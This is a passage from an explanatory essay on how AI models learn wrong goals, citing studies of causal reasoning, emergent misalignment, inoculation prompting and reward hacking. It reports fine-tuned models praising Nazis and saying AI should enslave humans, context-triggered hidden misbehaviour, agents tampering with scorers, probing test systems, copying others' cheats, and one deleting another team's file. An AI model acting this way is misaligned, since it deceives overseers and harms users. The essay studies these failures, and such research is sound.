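Someone who thinks faulty wiring, cats or passing lorries could also set off the alarm has less reason to suspect an intruder on a still night, so learning about the wind changes their judgement less. When Dettki and colleagues fitted a version of Cheng's causal power model to the answers, people seemed to allow more for unmentioned causes than most language models, which treated the stated causes as almost the only ones. The language models were better at following the problem as written, which might be a disadvantage when the description leaves things out. However, unmentioned causes do not explain why people linked the two independent causes, so that part of their bias remains.

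The researchers also replaced the variable names with random strings and inserted irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers throughout. Several other models' answers changed more, though step-by-step reasoning often made them more consistent. Success with meaningless names shows that a model can do more than repeat what it has read about interest rates or storms. But each problem stated which things caused which, so the models had to reason from a causal structure but did not have to discover it.

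### Which objects switch on the machine?

In a blicket test, the learner places objects on a machine to find out which ones, called blickets, switch it on. Under an "or" rule any blicket is enough, and under an "and" rule the machine needs all of them. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA largely failed to keep track of the evidence in written versions of such tasks.

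GX-Chen and colleagues let later models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, choose their own tests. Each model had up to 32 actions to find the two blickets among four or eight objects. These models also had difficulty with "and" rules, especially with eight objects, although the rule is not much harder in itself. A learner can put all eight objects on the machine, then take each one off and put it back before trying the next. Under the "and" rule, only removing a blicket switches the machine off. A program that always chose the most informative test identified the blickets every time under both rules.

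Poor experiments explained only part of the models' errors. When the researchers gave the models the program's test results, all of them improved under the "and" rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. Most also favoured "or" when earlier evidence pointed to "and", as adults do but four-year-olds do not. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from text written by adults. They reduced it by having a model list many possible rules, give them equal weight and choose tests to eliminate them.

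By 2026 the bias had almost disappeared in one model. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used four objects, two of which worked, and counted an answer as correct only if it identified both the objects and the rule.

| Learner | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
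| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 outperformed the average person under both rules, and when it succeeded under the "and" rule, it used about as many tests as people did. The paper emphasises that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" human participants, but those participants were chosen for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The other models still did much worse under the "and" rule.

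The same study found that people learned less from watching than from choosing their own tests. Another 102 people saw the same tests and results as the first group. Under the "and" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose the tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded. People seem to learn best from evidence that answers the question they have in mind.

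Models also tend to choose tests that should succeed if their current guess is right. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models and model settings could discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing new triples. Telling them to consider opposites or alternative rules raised the average success rate from 42% to as much as 56%. Fine-tuning on examples of this behaviour also improved performance on blicket tests.

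GPT-5's success was on a task with only four objects and a fixed rule. Broader tests from the second half of 2026 are less favourable. *CausalGame* (2026) tested agents in games with hidden mechanisms and found that none reasoned reliably about causes. In one game the agent sees only the drones that survive, so a design may look best only because its failures are missing from the data. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models are good at short yes-or-no questions about causes but weaker when an event in a long text has several causes of different strengths.

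Newer models do not always score higher. On generated questions that require causal calculations, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports 71.0% for GPT-4, 76.3% for GPT-5.2 and 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, though more reasoning effort might raise these scores. GPT-5's blicket results do not establish the limit of what current models can do, because the strongest public models of late 2026 are newer than any of these. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), for example, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in its tests of autonomous experiments.

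### Learning from evidence or recalling an answer

A language model may answer a causal question correctly from memory. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) argue that models' correct causal arguments reflect their training data, not discovery through intervention. They cite evidence that models do much worse on causal questions about events after their training data ends. The objection is strong for questions such as whether smoking causes cancer, and for multiple-choice tests where the wording may reveal the answer.

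The objection that the model remembered the answer is weaker for blicket tests, because the working objects vary from trial to trial. GPT-5 could not have remembered that objects 2 and 4 worked. Samiei and colleagues also called the objects "nexioms" to make the task less familiar. GPT-5 may well have remembered how to investigate, since psychologists have published blicket studies for over two decades. But people also learn experimental methods from others, and a model that applies a remembered method to new results has still learned which of these objects work.

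A remembered method can fail when the problem changes. Alderete and colleagues switched the machine's rule partway through the task and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without added structure. A plan the researchers wrote accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. It took the model through testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating its hypotheses and verifying them. This suggests that, at least in that task, the model could follow a good procedure more reliably than it could come up with one.

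Neither kind of success shows what goal a model learned in training. A model that read a description of CoinRun's training levels might correctly point out that the coin and the wall always occurred together, but the same model, if trained on those levels, could still pursue the wall. In a blicket test, the prompt contains every result, so the model can go back over them and compare explanations. During training, each reward changes the weights slightly, and the model has no list of past rewards from which to work out what it came to pursue.

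How a model learns from its prompt also doesn't determine how it learned in training. A softmax layer may show no blocking when it processes a list of examples, but gradient descent trained its weights with a shared error, so a feature the network learned early could still have blocked a later one. To find out which feature the model pursues, researchers have to separate the candidate features and observe its behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

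## Which explanation fine-tuning teaches a language model

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to teach a particular skill or style. The examples usually fit more than one explanation. If every answer is a computer program with a hidden security flaw, the model could learn to write such programs, to harm whoever is asking, or to produce whatever pleases the grader. Each of these goals would lead to the same training answers, just as "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" both earned the reward in CoinRun. The model's behaviour would differ only when someone asks it about something else.

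### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of questions they selected, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the questions were selected, these rates do not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary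 use.

The effect also occurs without code. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained GPT-4o on the numbers, which often included ones with bad associations, such as 666, without the instruction. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when their answers had to be formatted as Python code, because the format had become one of the cues for the behaviour.

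Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour in emergent misalignment is diffuse and not directed at a goal. The distinction is reasonable, since a model that recommends crime in one answer and praises dictators in the next is not competently pursuing any obvious goal. But both failures depend on which of several explanations training strengthens.

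### A stated reason takes the credit

One control experiment used the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the standard tests, so the insecure code could not have caused the misalignment by itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the assistant appears to have.

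Psychologists call it discounting when people give less credit to one possible cause of someone's behaviour because they know of another. If a colleague praises a product, you learn less about her tastes if you know that the manufacturer pays her. Explaining away an alarm by the wind is the same kind of inference. In the teaching control, malice, a general trait, gets less credit because the user's request also explains the behaviour.

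Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious and always write insecure code, while the rest are well-meaning and write it by accident 1% of the time. One insecure program then raises the probability that the assistant that wrote it is malicious from 1% to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. But if the user asked for insecure code and a well-meaning assistant would always comply, the probability stays at 1% however many insecure programs the assistant writes.

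This comparison is an interpretation. Betley and colleagues do not use the term "discounting" or cite work on conditioning. Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, without calculating the probability of an intention, so the result may only resemble discounting.

Later tests showed that the teaching request had not completely prevented misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the test questions inside a request to prepare class materials. GPT-4.1 models from the teaching control then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although the request stated that the answer contained no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. If the teaching request had fully explained the training answers, the models would have learned no general malice for a classroom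 setting to bring out. The GPT-4.1 models seem to have learned some malice and tied it to that setting.

### Naming the unwanted trait in advance

In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately state a reason for an unwanted trait. Before fine-tuning, they add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the trait, and they leave that sentence out when they later use the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025 under the same main title.

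Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting* with Spanish answers to maths problems, written in capital letters. The two traits always occurred together, so the model had no reason to learn one without the other. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different added sentences, then asked it about other subjects with only a neutral instruction to be concise.

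| Trait named in the training prompt | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model mostly learned the trait that the prompt had not named, but this result depended on the test prompt. With a different neutral instruction, the figure fell from 75% to 35%.

The same method, this time adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three sets of examples. One set contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code when the prompt did not include the sentence. They had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the general trait, as one would expect if the sentence accounted only for the trait it named.

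Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to CoinRun in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the others always scored lower. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews get higher scores if they mention ambience made it rely less on this spurious feature afterwards. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading data. Wordings that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse.

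In another of their tests, users proposed solutions to maths problems. In training the users were always right, and the model always agreed with them and praised them, so it could have learned to agree with correct solutions or to agree with everyone. Adding a statement that the solution was correct generally made the model less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. This fits discounting well, since the statement gives a reason to agree other than pleasing the user. But the wording mattered more than discounting would suggest. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

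Anthropic has since used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

### Discounting, overshadowing or blocking?

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This resembles learning from prediction error, though they don't cite conditioning theory either. In support of this explanation, Wichers and colleagues found that sentences that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and none of the sentences brought out the behaviour.

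A simple associative learner shows why this matters. Suppose a model's score for a trait is its general tendency plus the effect of any added sentence, and the logistic curve turns this score into a probability. The model starts with a 1% chance of showing the trait, and training raises this to 99% on the training prompts. Training changes the general tendency and the sentence's effect at the same rate.

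| Added sentence | Chance of the trait before training, with the sentence | Chance after training, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| One with no relevant meaning | 1% | 50% |
| One that asks for the trait | 90% | 3% |

The irrelevant sentence overshadows the general tendency by taking up half of the learning. The instruction to show the trait reduces learning of the general tendency much more because it already predicts the trait, so this case is closer to blocking than to overshadowing. The learner has no concept of a reason, so the success of inoculation does not show that a model discounts as people do.

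Overshadowing predicts that any noticeable sentence will give some protection if it is in every training prompt. The evidence is mostly against this. Tan and colleagues found no protection from a meaningless string or from a sentence that mentioned code but not errors, though the string could have failed because it wasn't noticeable enough. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites later work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, so overshadowing may contribute.

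Blocking requires earlier learning. Tan and colleagues tested this with invented associations, first teaching a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When the prompts in this second stage called the model a helpful assistant, it began to answer in German as Bob too, but when they called it Alice, it still answered in Spanish as Bob. Like the noise in Kamin's experiment, the name Alice already predicted the outcome, so the model had little left to learn. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters, however, one name worked about as well as a direct instruction and the other worked less well.

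Discounting and blocking both predict these results, but they make different predictions about sentences with the wrong meaning. An instruction to hate owls gives a model no reason to express love for them, so it should not lead to discounting. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on numbers from a model instructed to love owls, which raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding a sentence about hating owls during training prevented this increase, while a sentence about loving birds did not. The researchers conclude that this effect does not depend on meaning and suggest that the word "owl" itself had become more salient.

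A backward-blocking design could also separate the two accounts. After training the model on the teaching examples, researchers could give it evidence that the users had never taught a class. If the model had discounted its own malice because of the users' requests, it should now treat the insecure code as a sign of malice. The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts no such change, because evidence about the users would not alter the strength of an absent cue.

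### How the trait returns

If training ties a trait to the added sentence, similar sentences may bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues found this in GPT-4.1 models that they had inoculated against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence. The models gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

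They also trained models on 90 examples whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when asked in the format of those 90 examples. Inoculating ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this behaviour in nine of them. When the researchers restored the sentence, those nine gave the name almost every time. Some also gave it in up to 90% of answers when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", though others never did. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the name back.

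That last result is hard to explain by discounting, because the instruction forbids the behaviour. It makes more sense if the models had linked the behaviour to the wording or topic of the sentence. Later work supports this explanation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token in place of an ordinary phrase and found that negating the prompt often still brought out the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revived a trait most strongly also produced internal activity most similar to that of the original inoculation prompt.

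The link was sometimes narrower. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against the Hitler persona with a different sentence, only very similar prompts brought the persona back. When the training data were deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation sentence made GPT-4.1 misaligned about 22% of the time if another model had written the answers, but 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, harmless and opposite versions of the sentence had no effect. These results are consistent with prediction error, since a model predicts its own answers better.

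Examples of good behaviour can also confine a trait to a context instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to an ordinary question about making a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. A safety test that never mentioned the sea would therefore have missed the problem. Unlike CoinRun's training levels, these recipes contained a contrast that identified fish as the relevant cue. The model used that cue, but it applied what it learned about fish well beyond recipes.

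### What training on cheating teaches

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that returns the right answers for the listed tests and fails on everything else. A model trained on such a hack could learn that particular trick, a general preference for high scores, or a broad disregard for what people want.

In August 2025, *School of Reward Hacks*, by Mia Taylor and colleagues, found that training on hacks of harmless tasks could lead to broader misalignment. Tan and colleagues reproduced this with the same examples, and found no such effect from similar examples without hacks. Adding the "malicious, evil" sentence during training reduced the misalignment. Models trained this way still cheated on tasks like those in training, but were much less likely to write code that worked only for the listed tests.

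This generalisation does not always occur. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o trained on a different set of reward hacks gave no misaligned answers on the main test. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in this model than in one trained without hacks. The researchers treat the increased activity as a possible early warning, but it is weaker evidence than misaligned answers would be.

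These models all learned from written examples, whereas Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning in Anthropic's training environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that this also produced emergent misalignment, and that telling the models during training that hacking was allowed substantially reduced the misalignment. Discounting and prediction error both predict this result. Under discounting, the reason is that a hack is no longer evidence of disregard for instructions if the prompt permits it. After further training with human feedback, one model was still misaligned, but only in some contexts. Inoculation is less effective at stopping the cheating itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

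Under the test that Langosco and colleagues proposed, a rewarded hack is a fault in the reward, because the unwanted behaviour scores high. But misbehaviour can also spread to other tasks, where it was never rewarded. Whether it does depends on which explanation of the hacks the training strengthened.

### What a cheating rate leaves open

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who developed the standard method of training language models on human ratings, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton argued at the same event that training gives models an incentive to get high scores and does not teach them to help people. In an interview the same month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he gave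 no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

The argument is right that "help the user" and "get a high score" are confounded when an honest answer also gets the highest score, because the reward fits both equally well. If a hack scores higher, the reward favours the hack. But the same answers had different effects with different prompts in the inoculation experiments, so neither case determines what a model learns.

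Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job as cheating. In one case, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That could reflect a desire for a high score, an overly literal reading of the task, or carelessness about other people.

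These explanations predict different behaviour when the circumstances change.

| What the model may have learned | When it should cheat less |
|---|---|
| To get a high score | When cheating cannot raise the score |
| To finish the task as worded | When the instructions rule out the shortcut |
| To do what others in its position do | When nobody else has cheated |
| To disregard rules in general | In none of these cases |

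Two studies from 2026 varied some of these circumstances. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict prohibitions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the cheating therefore depended on what the instructions didn't rule out. But four models cheated more under some of the prohibitions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test system. This looks more like trying another way to get the answer than misunderstanding the rules.

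*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. An agent that wanted only a high score would have reason to copy an accepted cheat but little reason to copy a rejected one, so imitation probably played a part as well. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat lasted into a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen one, compared with 32% if they had not.

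Even a high and steady cheating rate would not identify a model's goal. Tan and colleagues found that models from the teaching control wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without a stated reason, but only the latter gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A test of their code alone would have found little difference.

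## Training changes that separate the goal from its correlates

Developers can separate the possible goals during training, without first testing which one a model has learned. The most direct way is to add contrast cases, in which the intended goal and a feature that usually accompanies it occur apart. In CoinRun, for example, developers can move some of the coins away from the end of the level.

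### How quickly contrast cases work

In the earlier example, the coin had a learning rate of 0.1 and the wall 0.4, and training left them with strengths of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose 1% of trials now show the wall without the coin or a reward. One of these contrast trials has the following effect.

| Stage | Coin | Wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contrast trial | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After one trial with the wall alone | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
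| After enough ordinary trials to remove the error | 0.264 | 0.736 | 1 |

The contrast trial removes 40% of the wall's strength. On the ordinary trials that follow, the reward exceeds the prediction. The wall is more salient than the coin, so it regains four fifths of what it lost, and the coin gains the other fifth. The wall's net loss is only 8% of its original strength.

If contrast cases make up a fraction *p* of the trials, the wall loses on average about 0.08*p* of its strength per trial. It therefore halves after about

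ln 2 / (0.08p)

trials. With p = 0.01 this is about 870 trials, only about nine of which are contrast cases. With p = 0.001 it is about 8,700. The wall's strength tends to zero and the coin's to 1, because no other values leave both kinds of trial without error. If the coin were harder to notice, with a learning rate of 0.01, the wall would regain nearly everything it lost and the half-life would exceed 7,000 trials. Something similar should happen in the small network with two weights per input, where the coin's weights are so small that it learns slowly at first.

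### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. A share of 2% greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares helped more. Even 2% provides a lot of evidence, because an agent that trains for 200 million steps plays at least 200,000 episodes, of which at least 4,000 would have a randomly placed coin. In those episodes, the agent gets a reward away from the wall if it bumps into the coin, and nothing if it runs past the coin to the wall.

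The contrast cases do not need to cover every coin position. Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of each level, and the trained agent could find coins anywhere in a level.

A maze game needed a larger change to training. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Larger regions improved performance, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent can do well in these mazes by heading for the corner and looking for the cheese only when it gets close. A similar strategy in CoinRun would take the agent past every coin, whereas the route to the corner of a maze may never go near the cheese.

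A second object can also provide contrast. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach a goal in mazes that also contained a distractor. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. In their model, when the features are equally salient, red gains value in proportion to the chance that the agent reaches neither object. Once the agent reliably reaches one of them, red stops gaining value, but the cross shape keeps gaining value and the ring shape keeps losing it. When they fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractors. Its loss was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for assigning equal probability to each outcome.

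### Training where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in their first theorem that training for the highest average reward can allow a policy that pursues the proxy if the levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. They therefore studied training that concentrates on the levels where the agent's regret is highest, meaning that its reward falls furthest short of the best possible.

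Their second theorem shows that minimising the worst-case regret avoids the problem. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and on average under any mixture of those levels. If reaching the coin is worth 1, a policy that runs to the wall and misses a moved coin has a regret of 1 in that level, so minimising worst-case regret rules it out, however rare such levels are.

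In practice, a program has to find the levels with high regret. One method, prioritised level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes draws new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them, and at other times trains the agent on stored ones. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels. If either method raised the share of contrast cases in the coin-and-wall example from 1% to 10%, the wall's half-life would fall from about 870 trials to about 90.

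The researchers tested both methods in three grid worlds, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution. When the mouse's cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training needed about 10% to learn the right goal, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1%, and training for much longer made it only slightly more robust. The simple rule above predicts that enough training will overcome any shortage of contrast cases, so it is too optimistic.

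The regret-based methods also performed worse than their theorem implies. All of them could fail when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, except ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, which worked at every positive share tested. Calculating regret exactly requires solving each level, which is easy in a small grid but not in most real tasks. The practical alternative estimates regret by comparing the agent's latest results with its best ever on that level. In a version of keys and chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so poor play looked close to the best possible and ACCEL gave those levels low priority.

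### Several hypotheses and requests for help

Moving the coin during training supplies evidence that the original rewards lacked, and regret-based training makes more use of such evidence where it exists. Another approach is to learn several explanations that fit the training data and check where they disagree, which shows what the data leaves undetermined. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes why this could help. If a network's built-in biases favour a spurious feature, ordinary training may find only the explanation that uses it, while a search for several explanations may also find the right one.

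In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn tested a method on image and text datasets that they had altered so that a spurious feature always matched the label. The method gives one network several outputs, which must all fit the labelled examples but are encouraged to give unrelated answers on unlabelled examples from a new situation. A few new labels then determine which output to use. For example, unlabelled images of waterbirds on land separate the bird from its usual background, but new labels are needed to determine which of the two the label follows.

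Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar approach to CoinRun, using ACE, their company's proprietary algorithm. After ordinary training, an agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these observations with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then look at a typical image for each and provide one bit of information by choosing between them.

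| Agent | Levels in which it collected the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The agent that pursued both rewards improved without knowing which was right, as expected of a learner that keeps both possibilities open. The comparison is not quite even, because the agent that used the person's choice also trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward, and the agent with ordinary training did not. The results also come from one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so nobody can examine how much it depends on that game.

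An agent could instead ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using an agent trained on moved coins as the mentor. The original agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. This improved its results, but it rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin.

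This is a natural result of learning from prediction error. The agent's action probabilities measure how sure it is of its next move, and an agent that has learned to run right can be sure of that move even if its training hasn't established what causes the reward. Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that detects unusual observations, but none of the methods they tried did better than asking for help at random.

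Training programs on the test levels themselves shows how much better an agent could do at deciding when to ask. One program received the game screen and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and seemed to respond to ledges. Both did far better than the earlier methods, but the difference between them suggests that the agent's late layers barely represent the coin. Earlier layers might still represent it, as in the image networks that had learned useful features without using them.

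*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger study, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, producing more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand control to an expert. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would only identify when the agent should ask for help, and the expert would still have to supply the missing evidence about the goal.

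### Extinction and renewal

Contrast cases may come too late to prevent a model from learning a wrong goal, so developers may have to correct it afterwards. Psychologists study a similar process called extinction, in which an animal gradually stops responding to a cue that is no longer followed by the outcome. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinction would eventually remove the association completely.

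Animals do not fully unlearn the association, however. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes extinction as learning to inhibit a response in a particular context. The main evidence is renewal, the return of the response when the context changes, which also appeared in Qiao's softmax networks. The response returns in the place where the animal first learned it. According to *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, it also returns in a new context, even if the original learning and the extinction took place in the same one. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons. Renewal matters for treating phobias because a fear that fades in a clinic may return elsewhere.

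The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain some renewal if the context counts as a cue. Suppose a tone has a strength of 1 and extinction takes place in a new cage that is equally salient. The tone and the cage share the negative error, so the tone falls to 0.5 and the cage to −0.5, and together they predict no food. Outside that cage the tone still predicts 0.5, because extinction removed only half the association and the cage cancelled the rest. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* also uses the context's strength to explain a related effect, in which fear of a cue returns after the animal receives the shock alone.

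*Context-Dependent Encoding of Fear and Extinction Memories in a Large-Scale Network Model* also gives a mixed account of this kind, at the level of neurons. It treats extinction as mainly new learning and only partly unlearning. In its simulation, changing the context after extinction switched activity from neurons that suppressed fear to neurons that expressed it.

In tasks without fear, only about 45–65% of people typically show renewal, according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*. A reminder of extinction can also weaken renewal. In *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025) found less renewal among students when the new context included a stimulus they associated with extinction.

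### Does later training erase a wrong goal?

Good behaviour after corrective training could result from either erasure or suppression. To find out which, researchers have to test the model outside the context in which it was corrected.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) separated the goal from its correlate in a language-model version of CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was always correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. When the researchers shuffled the options, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and answered only 26% of questions correctly. The same model trained on shuffled options answered about 67% correctly.

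Some of the models could still do the maths. According to a judging model, about two thirds of Qwen2.5-3B's answers contained reasoning that supported the right solution but ended with the wrong option. The share was 19% under a stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning. Several larger models kept solving the problems despite the same confounded reward.

The researchers then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mismatch between reasoning and answer almost disappeared. But on 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, compared with 72–80% for runs of this model before the extra training. Two runs of a Llama model also remained above 70%.

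The correction therefore did not always spread as far as the original habit had. This resembles renewal but does not clearly demonstrate it, because Qwen2.5-1.5B had not fully recovered on the maths questions either. Longer training might have removed the habit in both places, and the test had only 50 questions.

In a closer parallel, Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers then nearly disappeared from the standard test. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the original training, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%. Most of the misalignment came from two of the eight questions.

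Mixing the same kinds of data from the start had a very different effect. With 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o again looked almost entirely aligned in the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the test used the Python format. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%. A model can learn from such a mixture to behave badly only in a coding context. Helpful training after the insecure code seems to have removed most of the misbehaviour even in that context, so the 0.41% is better evidence that the erasure was incomplete than that a wrong goal survived intact behind a trigger.

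Later training may also fail to correct a wrong goal because it never tests that goal. Brown and Young's agent still valued blue diamonds after training on a red cross, possibly because its later mazes contained no diamonds and nothing blue.

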